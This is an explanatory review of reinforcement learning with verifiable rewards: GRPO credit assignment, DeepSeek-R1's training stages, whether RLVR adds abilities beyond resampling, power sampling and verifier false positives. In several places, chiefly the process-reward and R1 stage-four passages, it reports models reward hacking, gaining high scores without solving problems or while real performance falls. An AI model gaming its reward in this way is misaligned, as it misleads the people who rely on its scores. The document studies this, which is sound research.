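The verifier scores the response as a whole, and GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in it. If a correct solution contains a long detour that contributed nothing, the tokens in the detour still get +1.73. Every token in a solution with nine sound steps and one arithmetic slip gets −0.58, including those in the sound steps. Working out which tokens deserve the credit is called the credit assignment problem, and *A Brief Overview* (2026), a review of training methods, describes it as extremely difficult under GRPO.

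Training works anyway because useful steps are more common in correct responses. Suppose that in the group of eight, both correct responses and two of the wrong ones check a result by substituting it back into the equation. The advantages of those four responses add up to 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58, or about +2.3, so checking becomes more likely. If a filler phrase instead appears in one correct response and three wrong ones, which is half of each, the advantages of those four responses cancel out.

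But if the phrase happens to appear in both correct responses and only one wrong one, its total is +2.9, higher than the useful check's total. Only averaging over many groups removes this kind of luck, but it doesn't remove a bad step that regularly leads to correct answers. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge*, for example, the policy rewrites a string step by step until it reaches a target. The reward requires the steps to connect and end at the target, but it doesn't check that each rewrite follows the rules, so an invalid shortcut would earn the full reward.

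Process rewards are the obvious remedy. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version for GRPO in which a process reward model scores each step, and the algorithm normalises the scores across all steps in the group. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its step and all later steps. If a solution's three steps have normalised scores of +1, +0.5 and −2, the tokens in those steps get advantages of −0.5, −1.5 and −2. The bad final step still makes the advantage of the sound first step negative, but the first step is penalised much less than the final one.

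In *DeepSeekMath*'s experiments with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, these step rewards did better than a single reward per response on two benchmarks. DeepSeek-AI nevertheless trained R1 without them, for three reasons:

- It is hard to define what counts as a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale.
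- A learned process reward model leads to reward hacking, in which the policy gets high scores without solving the problem. Retraining the model to prevent this takes more compute and complicates the system.

According to *DeepSeekMath*, about 20% of the human labels in PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues' dataset of 800,000 step labels, are wrong. DeepSeek-AI still considered process reward models good for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but not worth their overhead in large-scale training.

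The two results don't necessarily conflict. *DeepSeekMath* limited responses to 1,024 tokens, while R1-Zero could write at least 32,768. Steps are easier to separate in a short textbook-style solution than in a long one that backtracks. R1-Zero's long training run would also have given the policy more chances to exploit a flawed scorer.

Some newer methods get a signal for every token without scoring steps. In on-policy self-distillation, which *PaperGym* (2026) combines with GRPO, one model acts as both teacher and student. The student writes a response from the problem alone. The teacher also sees the answer, and training moves the student's probability for each token towards the teacher's. But the teacher may rely on information the student won't have, so the student can learn to write as if it already knew the answer.

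### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. It used a fixed prompt to tell the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another, without suggesting how to reason. The model received one rule-based reward for a correct answer, judged by answer matching or test cases, and another for using the tags. The two rewards were added with equal weight. DeepSeek-AI left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to check them.

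R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this single stage, and a majority vote among 16 responses raised the final score to 86.7%. On MATH, its accuracy at the hardest of five difficulty levels rose from about 55% to 90%, while its accuracy at the three easiest reached 90–95% early in training.

AIME 2024 took place before the July 2024 cutoff of V3-Base's training data, so the data may include some of its problems despite DeepSeek-AI's filters, which can't catch paraphrases. The 2024 Chinese National High School Mathematics Olympiad is a cleaner test because it took place after the cutoff. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary assistant DeepSeek-AI made from the same pretrained model.

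R1-Zero was less useful as a product because it mixed English and Chinese within a response, its reasoning was hard to read, and it was weak at writing and other tasks its training didn't cover. DeepSeek-AI therefore made DeepSeek-R1 in four stages. The table gives the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 after each stage. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a judge model compares responses to open-ended requests.

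| Stage | AIME 2024 (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| 1. Imitation of a few thousand readable chains of thought | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| 2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| 3. Imitation of about 800,000 selected examples | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| 4. Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general tasks | 79.8 | 87.6 |

For the first stage, DeepSeek-AI sampled R1-Zero's own solutions, kept the correct and readable ones, and had people and a language model rewrite them in a conversational style. The second stage added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This reward made responses easier to read but slightly reduced programming performance.

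The fourth stage kept rule-based rewards for reasoning and used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek-AI introduced these preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 updates because longer training against them led to reward hacking. In one experiment, the helpfulness reward kept rising while competitive programming performance fell.

Most of the improvement in mathematics thus came from rewards for answers that rules could check, while the last stage mostly improved how well the model followed instructions and pleased users. R1's final AIME score was only two points above R1-Zero's. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the journal version of the work, that the method needs hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough compute more than it needs large-scale human annotation.

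### How recipes had changed by 2026

R1 went through its stages as one model, with training on mathematics, programming and science mixed together. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek-AI instead trained a separate expert model for each domain, such as mathematics, coding, instruction following and agent tasks (jobs that take a model many actions). Each expert first imitated high-quality examples from its domain and then was trained using GRPO with rewards designed for that domain.

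DeepSeek-AI then combined the experts into a single student model through on-policy distillation. In this final stage, the student writes its own responses, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the experts. The student gets a signal for every token instead of one verdict per response, and the rewards that trained the experts affect it only indirectly.

*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a simpler recipe, closer to R1's second stage. The developers trained two versions of the model, including one for reasoning, first by imitation and then by RLVR. The reasoning version got harder problems, including a set requiring long mathematical solutions. Every question had an automatic check, so the developers didn't use a learned reward model, which they feared could add noise that obscured the useful signal.

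*Olmo 3*'s version of GRPO uses r_i minus the group mean as the advantage, without dividing by the standard deviation. In a group of eight, a single correct response then gets +0.875 instead of +2.65, while a correct response in an evenly split group gets +0.5 instead of +1. Questions that the policy almost always or almost never solves therefore have less relative weight than under the original formula. DAPO, which *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses, still divides by the standard deviation but requires every group to contain at least one correct and one wrong response.

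### Training on the samples that pass

The third stage of R1's training is an example of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which combines elements of resampling and RLVR:

1. Sample several responses to each training question.
2. Use a verifier to discard the wrong ones.
3. Train a model to imitate the rest.

The first two steps are ordinary resampling with a verifier, except that the accepted responses become training examples. The third step changes the model's weights, as RLVR does. STaR, an early version from 2022, repeats this cycle, and each round trains the model on its own chains of thought that led to correct answers.

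Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains the model only on correct responses. In the group of eight, the model would learn to imitate the two correct responses equally and ignore the other six, whereas GRPO also makes the six wrong ones less probable. The two methods also weight questions differently. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a question with seven correct responses out of eight supplies seven examples, and a question with one supplies only one, so easy questions dominate unless developers limit the number of examples from each. Under GRPO, the positive advantages add up to 2.65 for either question.

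*DeepSeekMath* compared several methods on the same 1.3-billion-parameter model. Plain rejection-sampling fine-tuning drew all its samples from the starting model, while the online version drew them from the current policy. The two did about equally well early in training, when the policy had barely changed, but the online version was clearly better later. GRPO did better than both. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of learning from failures, because GRPO used graded scores from a learned reward model, while the fine-tuning methods used only whether the answer was correct.

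R1's training shows how much a model can learn from filtered samples when they come from a strong model. For the third stage, DeepSeek-AI sampled responses from a second-stage model and kept about 600,000 correct reasoning responses. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, then trained V3-Base afresh on the combined set. V3-Base reached 78.1% on AIME 2024 by imitation alone, compared with 74.0% for the model at the end of the second stage.

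Smaller models can benefit even more from imitation. DeepSeek-AI ran more than 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which then scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. The same starting model scored 72.6% when it was trained to imitate the 800,000 examples instead. This still required training a stronger model first, which in this case took reinforcement learning.

### What the model keeps after training

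After the verifier is removed, the trained weights still make some ways of responding more probable, including checking and correcting work. DeepSeek-AI counted ten words associated with reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", in R1-Zero's responses, and found that their number rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after update 8,000. In one algebra problem, an intermediate version of the model stopped partway through its derivation, wrote that it was having an "aha moment" and went back to the original equation.

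Word counts show that the model writes more reflectively, but they don't measure how often its checks find a mistake. The reflective style also has more than one source. V3-Base's pretraining data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, so it may have learned some reasoning patterns before reinforcement learning began. R1's first-person manner comes largely from the rewritten examples in its first stage. DeepSeek-AI cautions that the vivid reasoning reflects the company's design choices more than any humanlike intelligence.

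To rule out copying from earlier reasoning models, DeepSeek-AI also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out a month before OpenAI's o1. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce large gains without examples from a reasoning model. This result doesn't show whether the model gained new abilities or learned to use old ones more reliably.

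Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, traced how training changed which attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, contributed to a model's output on AIME problems. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate reasoning brought many new heads into use, and most of them stayed. With GRPO, heads came into and fell out of use as the reward fluctuated, and only a few new ones remained at the end. This suggests that GRPO mostly adjusts mechanisms the model already has.

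Their evidence that these heads cause better reasoning is weaker. Switching off the heads that had emerged in a small model trained on R1's outputs reduced its AIME 2024 score from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. In a larger model, switching off the corresponding heads raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

A learned check is only more text from the same model. The model can substitute a number back into an equation, but it has no reference answer to compare with its own, and it can run a program's tests only if someone gives it the tests and the tools. If it misread the question, it may check its answer against the same misreading. DeepSeek-AI reports that R1's chains of thought sometimes aren't thorough or get stuck on a wrong line of reasoning. At 79.8% accuracy, R1 gets about six of the 30 AIME problems wrong on a single attempt, and no external verifier rejects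 those answers.

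## Does training add abilities that resampling the original model cannot reach?

If a verifier never makes a mistake, resampling solves every question that the base model can answer correctly, given enough samples. RLVR might only make those correct answers more probable, in which case the trained model needs fewer samples but solves no new questions. If training adds abilities, the trained model should also solve questions that the base model keeps failing.

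Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model gives every token some probability, so it could produce any finite response by luck. Researchers therefore set a sampling budget, such as 256 or 8,192 attempts, and count a question as out of reach if the model fails every attempt.

### The link between training and resampling

Wu and colleagues treat the common RLVR algorithms as versions of one objective, which adds up the average reward and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model. For a single question, let π₀(y) be the probability that the base model writes response y, π(y) the probability under the policy, and r(y) the reward, which is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The objective is

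$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they move apart. The number β sets the size of the penalty, as it does in GRPO. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

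The denominator would be a probability distribution if its values added up to 1. Dividing it by its total, Z, fixes this and changes J only by a constant. What remains is −β times the divergence between π and the new distribution, so J is highest when the two are equal:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

The best policy therefore multiplies the odds of a correct response by exp(1/β). In the running example, the base model is right on 20% of samples, so the odds are 1 to 4. At β = 0.5 the multiplier is e², or about 7.4, which raises the odds to 7.4 to 4 and the success rate to about 65%. The success rate would be 40% at β = 1 and 97% at β = 0.2.

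As β falls towards zero, the probability of wrong responses goes to zero and the correct ones keep their relative probabilities. If the base model is right with probability p, each correct response y ends up with probability π₀(y)/p. Resampling until the verifier accepts gives the same distribution. It returns a correct response y on the first draw with probability π₀(y), on the second with probability (1 − p)π₀(y), and so on, which sums to π₀(y)/p. In the example, resampling takes five draws on average to produce a correct response, while the ideal trained model takes one.

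This ideal policy would also keep the base model's variety of correct solutions. If the base model writes one correct solution twice as often as another, so does the ideal policy. The chance of a correct answer never falls on any question, so pass@k can't fall for any k. If real training lowers pass@k, the cause must be some difference between that training and the derivation.

### Where the equivalence breaks down

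- **Finite training.** Take a question that the base model gets right once in a million samples. At β = 0.05, the formula gives the optimal policy a success rate above 99%. In practice, a group of 16 responses will almost never contain a correct one, so GRPO has nothing to learn from.
- **Transfer between prompts.** The derivation treats each question separately, but one set of weights answers them all. A method that the model learns on easier questions may make a one-in-a-million answer common. It may also displace an approach that some other question needed.
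- **Repeated updates from new samples.** After each update, the policy draws its next responses from its new distribution. It can build on a rare success and reach responses that the base model would practically never write. The same process compounds luck, because a correct solution that happens to appear early becomes more probable and so appears more often.
- **No divergence penalty.** Some developers omit the penalty, as in *Olmo 3*. When β is exactly zero, the objective depends only on how often the policy is right. A policy that always repeats one correct solution is then as good as a policy that knows a hundred.

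Some of these differences could let training go beyond resampling, and some could make it fall short. Only measurements can show which effect is larger.

### Base models overtake trained models as samples increase

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions at large values of k. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, on six benchmarks ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2024. They also tested programming and questions about images. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, without worked examples.

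The trained models were ahead at k = 1. The base models caught up as k reached the tens or hundreds, then overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. A more strongly trained model, Oat-Zero-7B, started nearly 30 points ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 but eventually fell behind as k increased.

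A small example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a benchmark has two questions, and the base model answers one correctly in 38% of samples and the other in 2%. Training raises the first figure to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Pass@1 rises from 20% to 45%, but pass@128 falls from 96% to 50%, and the base model is ahead from five samples onward.

Yue and colleagues saw this pattern in individual questions. After training, more questions had success rates near 100%, but more questions also had success rates of zero. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could solve. During one training run, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

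They also checked whether the base model could already produce the trained model's reasoning. For two AIME problems, they measured the probability the base model assigned to 16 of the trained model's responses. The probabilities matched those of the base model's most typical responses. Two problems are a small sample, but the result is consistent with training having made the model favor a way of writing the base model already used.

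Changing the training method made little difference. Six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, left the trained model's pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Sampling 32 responses per question in training instead of 8 helped slightly, as did a higher temperature at test time, but neither closed the gap. Adding a small divergence penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. The derivation would suggest the opposite, so such a penalty doesn't reliably protect variety in practice.

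Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's responses, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored well above its base model across the whole pass@k curve. This makes sense because the distilled model was trained on complete solutions from a much larger model, whereas RLVR uses only a model's own attempts and the verifier's verdicts on them.

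From these results, Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes sampling more efficient without adding new reasoning, and that the base model sets the limit. The crossing curves are good evidence that sampling becomes more efficient. It is harder to establish that training adds no new reasoning, because the total number of questions solved can fall even when the model has learned to solve some new ones.

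The base model's lead is also of limited use without a reliable verifier. In the running example, success levels off at 69% no matter how many samples the system draws, whereas a trained model achieves its higher pass@1 without a verifier at inference.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

A base model can reach a correct answer through wrong reasoning, and this happens more often as it draws more samples. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k therefore overstates what base models can do. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts a question as solved only if at least one of K responses has both a correct answer and a complete, error-free chain of thought.

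The researchers used a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters to judge the chains of thought, and checked some of its verdicts by hand. They then compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained using DAPO. By this measure, the trained model was better at every K tested, up to 1,024 attempts. If the judge is right, the trained model finds sound solutions to some questions for which the base model produces none in 1,024 attempts.

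Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours sound reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer. The proof assumes that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does, and that groups are large enough to give stable averages. For example, if 16% of responses have sound reasoning and the right answer, 4% have faulty reasoning but the right answer by luck, and 80% have faulty reasoning and a wrong answer, the mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Every correct response then gets an advantage of +2 and every wrong one gets −0.5. Responses with sound reasoning average +2, while those with faulty reasoning average −0.38 because most of them are wrong.

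The guarantee applies only to the average, so the policy can still learn a faulty shortcut that usually works. The theorem also doesn't show whether the reasoning is new, since training could raise the share of sound solutions by repeating ones the base model already wrote.

Yue and colleagues had checked for lucky answers by reading some of the reasoning themselves. On GSM8K questions that a model solved on fewer than 5% of samples, the base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for five of six questions, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the trained model for four of six. They also found crossing curves on programming tasks, where passing every unit test by guesswork is nearly impossible.

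These hand checks cover few questions, but they make it unlikely that luck explains the whole result. Part of the disagreement may come from requiring complete reasoning. A base model often writes tersely, so a strict judge could reject a valid solution for skipping steps. But Wen and colleagues also cite a different model whose lead persisted on recent programming problems, where guessing can't help much either, so the curves don't cross for every model and benchmark.

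### Counting the questions gained and lost

Wu and colleagues replaced the overall totals with a count of individual questions. They sampled the base and trained models equally often and recorded whether each model solved each question at least once. For mathematics, they drew 4,096 or 8,192 samples per question from most models, and for some logic puzzles up to 16,384. Five of their comparisons, covering mathematics and other reasoning tasks, gave these counts:

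| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2, 1.5B parameters | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

For every model, more questions became unsolvable than became solvable. Both groups were small compared with the set of questions that stayed solvable, so most of the improvement in pass@1 came from solving the same questions more reliably. On a difficult graph-colouring task, for example, ProRL raised the single-sample success rate from 12% to 96%, but the original and trained models both solved every question with 2,048 samples.

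Some of the gains and losses are due to chance. If a model solves a question once in 256 samples on average, a test with 256 samples has about a 63% chance of finding a solution. Two such tests of the same model would disagree about that question nearly half the time. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so it doesn't explain why ProRL lost 175 questions and gained only 48.

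ProRL is a useful test because it is designed for long training, with a divergence penalty, periodic replacement of the reference model, and other measures to keep the policy exploring. On three puzzle tasks, an earlier version stayed ahead of the base model up to the largest number of samples tested. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, it scored 28% with one sample, compared with 4% for the base model, but fell behind at 1,024 samples, where it scored 30% and the base model scored 40%. Its pass@8192 on AIME 2024 was 83.3%, compared with 93.3% for the base model, a difference of three problems.

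Gains can also be temporary. Wu and colleagues tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of DAPO training. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, some intermediate versions could solve more questions than the starting model, but the final version solved fewer. On OlympiadBench, pass@256 fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. Questions lost rose from 22 at step 30 to 61 at step 300, while questions gained fell from 13 to 5.

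The most direct comparison with imitation started from one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and used one dataset for both kinds of training. On Minerva, the results (%) were:

| Training | One sample | 256 samples |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.2 |
| Imitation of worked solutions | 36.0 | 66.9 |
| RLVR with DAPO | 40.8 | 55.2 |

Imitation never reduced the number of solvable questions on the six benchmarks. RLVR reduced it on four and raised it on the other two, both AIME exams. The same starting model could therefore learn to solve more questions, but RLVR usually didn't achieve this.

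### How training loses solutions

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trace the losses to continued training on questions the model can already solve. Standard training draws about eight responses per question. If one is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which implies a pass@256 of almost exactly 100%. Further updates can still raise pass@1 but can barely raise pass@256, and they can concentrate probability on the correct solutions the policy already favours.

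Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over the MATH training set. The share of questions the model answered correctly in at least seven of eight responses rose from 16.0% to 64.3%, so most of the later training was on questions from which it had little left to learn. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping after the fifth pass would have kept nearly all the pass@1 accuracy and avoided most of the drop in pass@256.

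Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, located the point in a response where variety disappears. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine three or four numbers to make a target. A program can list every valid solution, so they could measure how many of the possible solutions a model found in 320 samples. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and got these results (%):

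| Training step | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Share of all solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 22.8 | 9.7 |
| 50 | 5.1 | 59.6 | 33.7 |
| 150 | 32.3 | 45.7 | 15.2 |
| 275 | 28.5 | 38.5 | 11.1 |

Pass@256 rose and then fell, but it ended higher than it started. Formatting explains part of the early rise, since fewer than 3% of the untrained model's responses were in a valid format. It can't explain the later fall. Even on puzzles that the model could solve at both step 50 and step 275, it found fewer of the possible solutions at step 275.

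The changes were mostly in the opening of the response. Zhou and Li grouped solutions by their first number and operation, such as "4 ×". When they supplied an opening that the final model rarely chose, its rate of completing a solution of that type rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. The step-50 model completed only 11.3% after the same kind of opening. Training had made the model better at completing these solutions but much less likely to start them. Pass@k reflects only the second effect, because a solution the model never starts counts as one it can't find.

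### Training that reaches new questions

Chen and colleagues looked for gains that a net loss could hide. Early in ordinary RLVR, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, though a larger number went from solvable to unsolved. They then restricted updates to questions for which all eight sampled responses were wrong. With no correct response to reinforce, these updates can only make the wrong answers less probable. Plain GRPO would not update the model on such questions. This training raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with the view that RLVR can never extend what a model can solve.

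Another way to get past the lack of correct responses is to supply some. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, repeat three steps, three times over:

1. Draw up to 256 responses per question to find out which questions the current model solves easily, rarely or never.
2. Choose ten questions that it rarely solves and ten that it just fails to solve, and train it to imitate a teacher's worked solutions to them.
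3. Run GRPO on questions of suitable difficulty, with enough solvable ones to provide a reward.

Across five models tested on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, the method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became able to solve 90 of the 170 problems that it never solved before this training.

The gain comes partly from the teacher's solutions, which contain information that the base model didn't produce, and not only from verifier rewards. The baselines are also suspiciously low. One of the five models was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, yet its starting pass@1 on MATH-500 was only 15.2%. Response limits or answer formats may have lowered its score, in which case some of the improvement came from learning to give an answer within those constraints. Ordinary RLVR also raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME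 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did. The experiment still shows that a little outside help can give reinforcement learning a starting point that the model's own samples don't provide.

When a model uses tools, resampling is also limited by the number of tool calls allowed in each sample. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, a model has to search for the director and then use the name in a second search, so drawing more samples doesn't help if each one is allowed only one search. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore measured how success varied with both the number of attempts and the number of searches per attempt. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions, either with GRPO or by having it imitate expert search sequences.

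On 100 two-step questions, with 64 attempts per question and up to five searches each, the base model solved 77 and the GRPO model solved 81. The GRPO model solved five questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. It was slightly worse with a single attempt (33.5% compared with 36.3%), so its advantage appeared only with more attempts, the reverse of the usual pattern. On MATH-500 problems, which weren't part of the training, each model solved 84 of 100.

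The evidence is weak for Zhai and colleagues' claim that this is a real expansion of ability. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changed questions would split at least as unevenly as five to one about 22% of the time. Sixty-four attempts are also too few to call a question unsolvable, since a model that succeeds on 1% of attempts would fail all 64 about half the time. The evidence for an advantage over imitation is stronger. The GRPO model solved nine questions that the imitation model missed, and missed only one of the 73 that the imitation model solved.

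That result is the opposite of the Minerva comparison, in which imitation preserved more solutions than RLVR did. The examples imitated in the two comparisons were very different. After imitating 200 standardised sequences, the search model tried an average of 15 different search sequences per question, compared with 40 for the base model and 46 for the GRPO model. Imitation can therefore narrow a model as much as RLVR if the examples are few and uniform.

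### Getting better answers without training or a verifier

If RLVR mainly makes a model's more probable solutions even more probable, a sampling method might do the same without changing the weights. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with power sampling, which aims to draw each response with a probability proportional to p^α, where p is its usual probability. They used α = 4, so a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. The method uses no rewards, reference answers or verifier.

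Whether power sampling helps depends on how probability is spread among the wrong responses. Suppose a single correct response has a probability of 20%, and 16 wrong responses have 5% each. Raising each probability to the fourth power and rescaling gives the correct response 94%. But if one wrong response has 30% and ten others have 5% each, the correct response falls to 16%. Much like majority voting, power sampling favors the responses the model already produces most often, whether they are right or wrong.

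A low temperature also favours probable text, but it works one token at a time. In an example from *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026), a model begins 60% of its responses with a guess and 40% with a plan. Responses that begin with a plan reach the right answer 95% of the time, compared with 55% for those that begin with a guess. At a temperature of 0.25, the model begins with a guess 83% of the time, because guessing is the more common first step. Power sampling instead favours whole responses that are probable. The most probable one is a plan followed by the right answer, so the share of responses that begin with a plan rises to 55%. Overall accuracy is 71% with ordinary sampling, 74% at the low temperature and 86% with power sampling.

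Calculating these probabilities exactly would require adding up every possible response, so Karan and Du use an approximation:

1. Write the next block of 192 tokens at a low temperature.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
3. Compare the two versions. Accept or reject the new one at random, with a higher chance of accepting it if the model finds it more probable. The calculation corrects for how likely each version was to be proposed.
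4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then go on to the next block.

This generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH-500. Ji and colleagues replaced the repeated rewriting with short look-aheads. At selected points, their method takes eight candidate tokens, writes eight continuations of each, and uses the continuations' probabilities to estimate which candidates lead to more probable responses. It was up to ten times faster than the repeated rewriting. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes another sampler for the same target that develops several responses in parallel and takes only slightly longer than ordinary sampling.

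The results (%) for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with GRPO trained only on the MATH training set, were:

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling, Karan and Du | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Power sampling, Ji and colleagues | 75.8 | 60.4 | 40.9 |
| Majority vote among 16 | 78.9 | 59.1 | 38.4 |
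| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

GRPO gains 29 points on MATH-500. Lowering the temperature gives 19 of those points, power sampling gives 25 or 26, and a majority vote gives all 29. Most of the improvement was therefore available from the base model's probabilities, without a verifier.

The programming scores make the comparison look more favourable to power sampling than it is, because the GRPO models were trained only on mathematics. With another model, Phi-3.5-mini, power sampling beat GRPO by 59.8 points on HumanEval, but GRPO had lowered the model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%. GRPO had also barely changed the model's MATH-500 score, so a better training run would have been a harder test for power sampling.

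Power sampling also preserves more variety than GRPO. Ji and colleagues drew eight responses to each of 100 MATH-500 problems and found that answers repeated 62.5% of the time with power sampling and 83.3% with GRPO. Karan and Du found that power sampling's pass@k stayed above GRPO's for every k greater than 1 and converged with the base model's at large k. When Ji and colleagues applied power sampling to a DeepSeek model already trained with GRPO, its MATH-500 score rose only from 49.2% to 50.2%, as expected if GRPO had already done most of the sharpening.

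Similar scores don't prove that the two methods solve the same questions or work in the same way. GRPO could have taught the model something new on some questions and made it worse on others, as the counts of gains and losses suggest. The training was also modest, and the GRPO model's responses on MATH-500 averaged only 671 tokens, compared with 600 for the base model. Sharpening accounts for most of the gain in a short run on school-competition mathematics, but these experiments did not test whether it could produce a gain as large as R1-Zero's on AIME.

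## What happens in each approach when the verifier is wrong?

A verifier can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. In resampling, rejecting a correct answer usually just means drawing another sample, but a wrong answer that is accepted can reach the user. In RLVR, both errors change the rewards, so an error on one training question can affect the model's answers to other questions long afterwards.

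### A weaker model can't always sample its way to a stronger model's accuracy

Stroebl and colleagues measured false positives on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks. They used the benchmarks' original unit tests as the verifier, and counted a program as correct only if it also passed HumanEval+ or MBPP+, extended versions with many more tests. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval, and 50 on MBPP.

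Of the programs that passed the original tests, a larger share was wrong when a weaker model had written them. The trend was close to a straight line across several model families. Since precision is the ceiling on resampling, a weaker model can never catch up with one attempt by a stronger model if

$$P_{\text{strong}}(\text{correct})>P_{\text{weak}}(\text{correct}\mid\text{passes the tests}).$$

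For example, if 85% of a weak model's passing programs are correct and a strong model is right on 88% of single attempts, the weak model remains less accurate however many programs it writes. On both benchmarks, some of the weaker models could not reach GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy for this reason.

Tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect. The original tests had precision below 90% on 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, and the difference between weak and strong models was larger on these tasks. Stroebl and colleagues also read ten of the false positives. Some had logical errors, some mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and some were too slow on large inputs. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also rounded them down to integers. It passed because the original tests contained only integers.

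The extended tests aren't a perfect standard either. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. In one of those studies, only about half of the MBPP programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones were wrong on inspection. Stroebl and colleagues' error rates may therefore be too high. Ambiguous tasks would explain the trend only if they penalised weaker models more than stronger ones, which the researchers consider unlikely but did not test.

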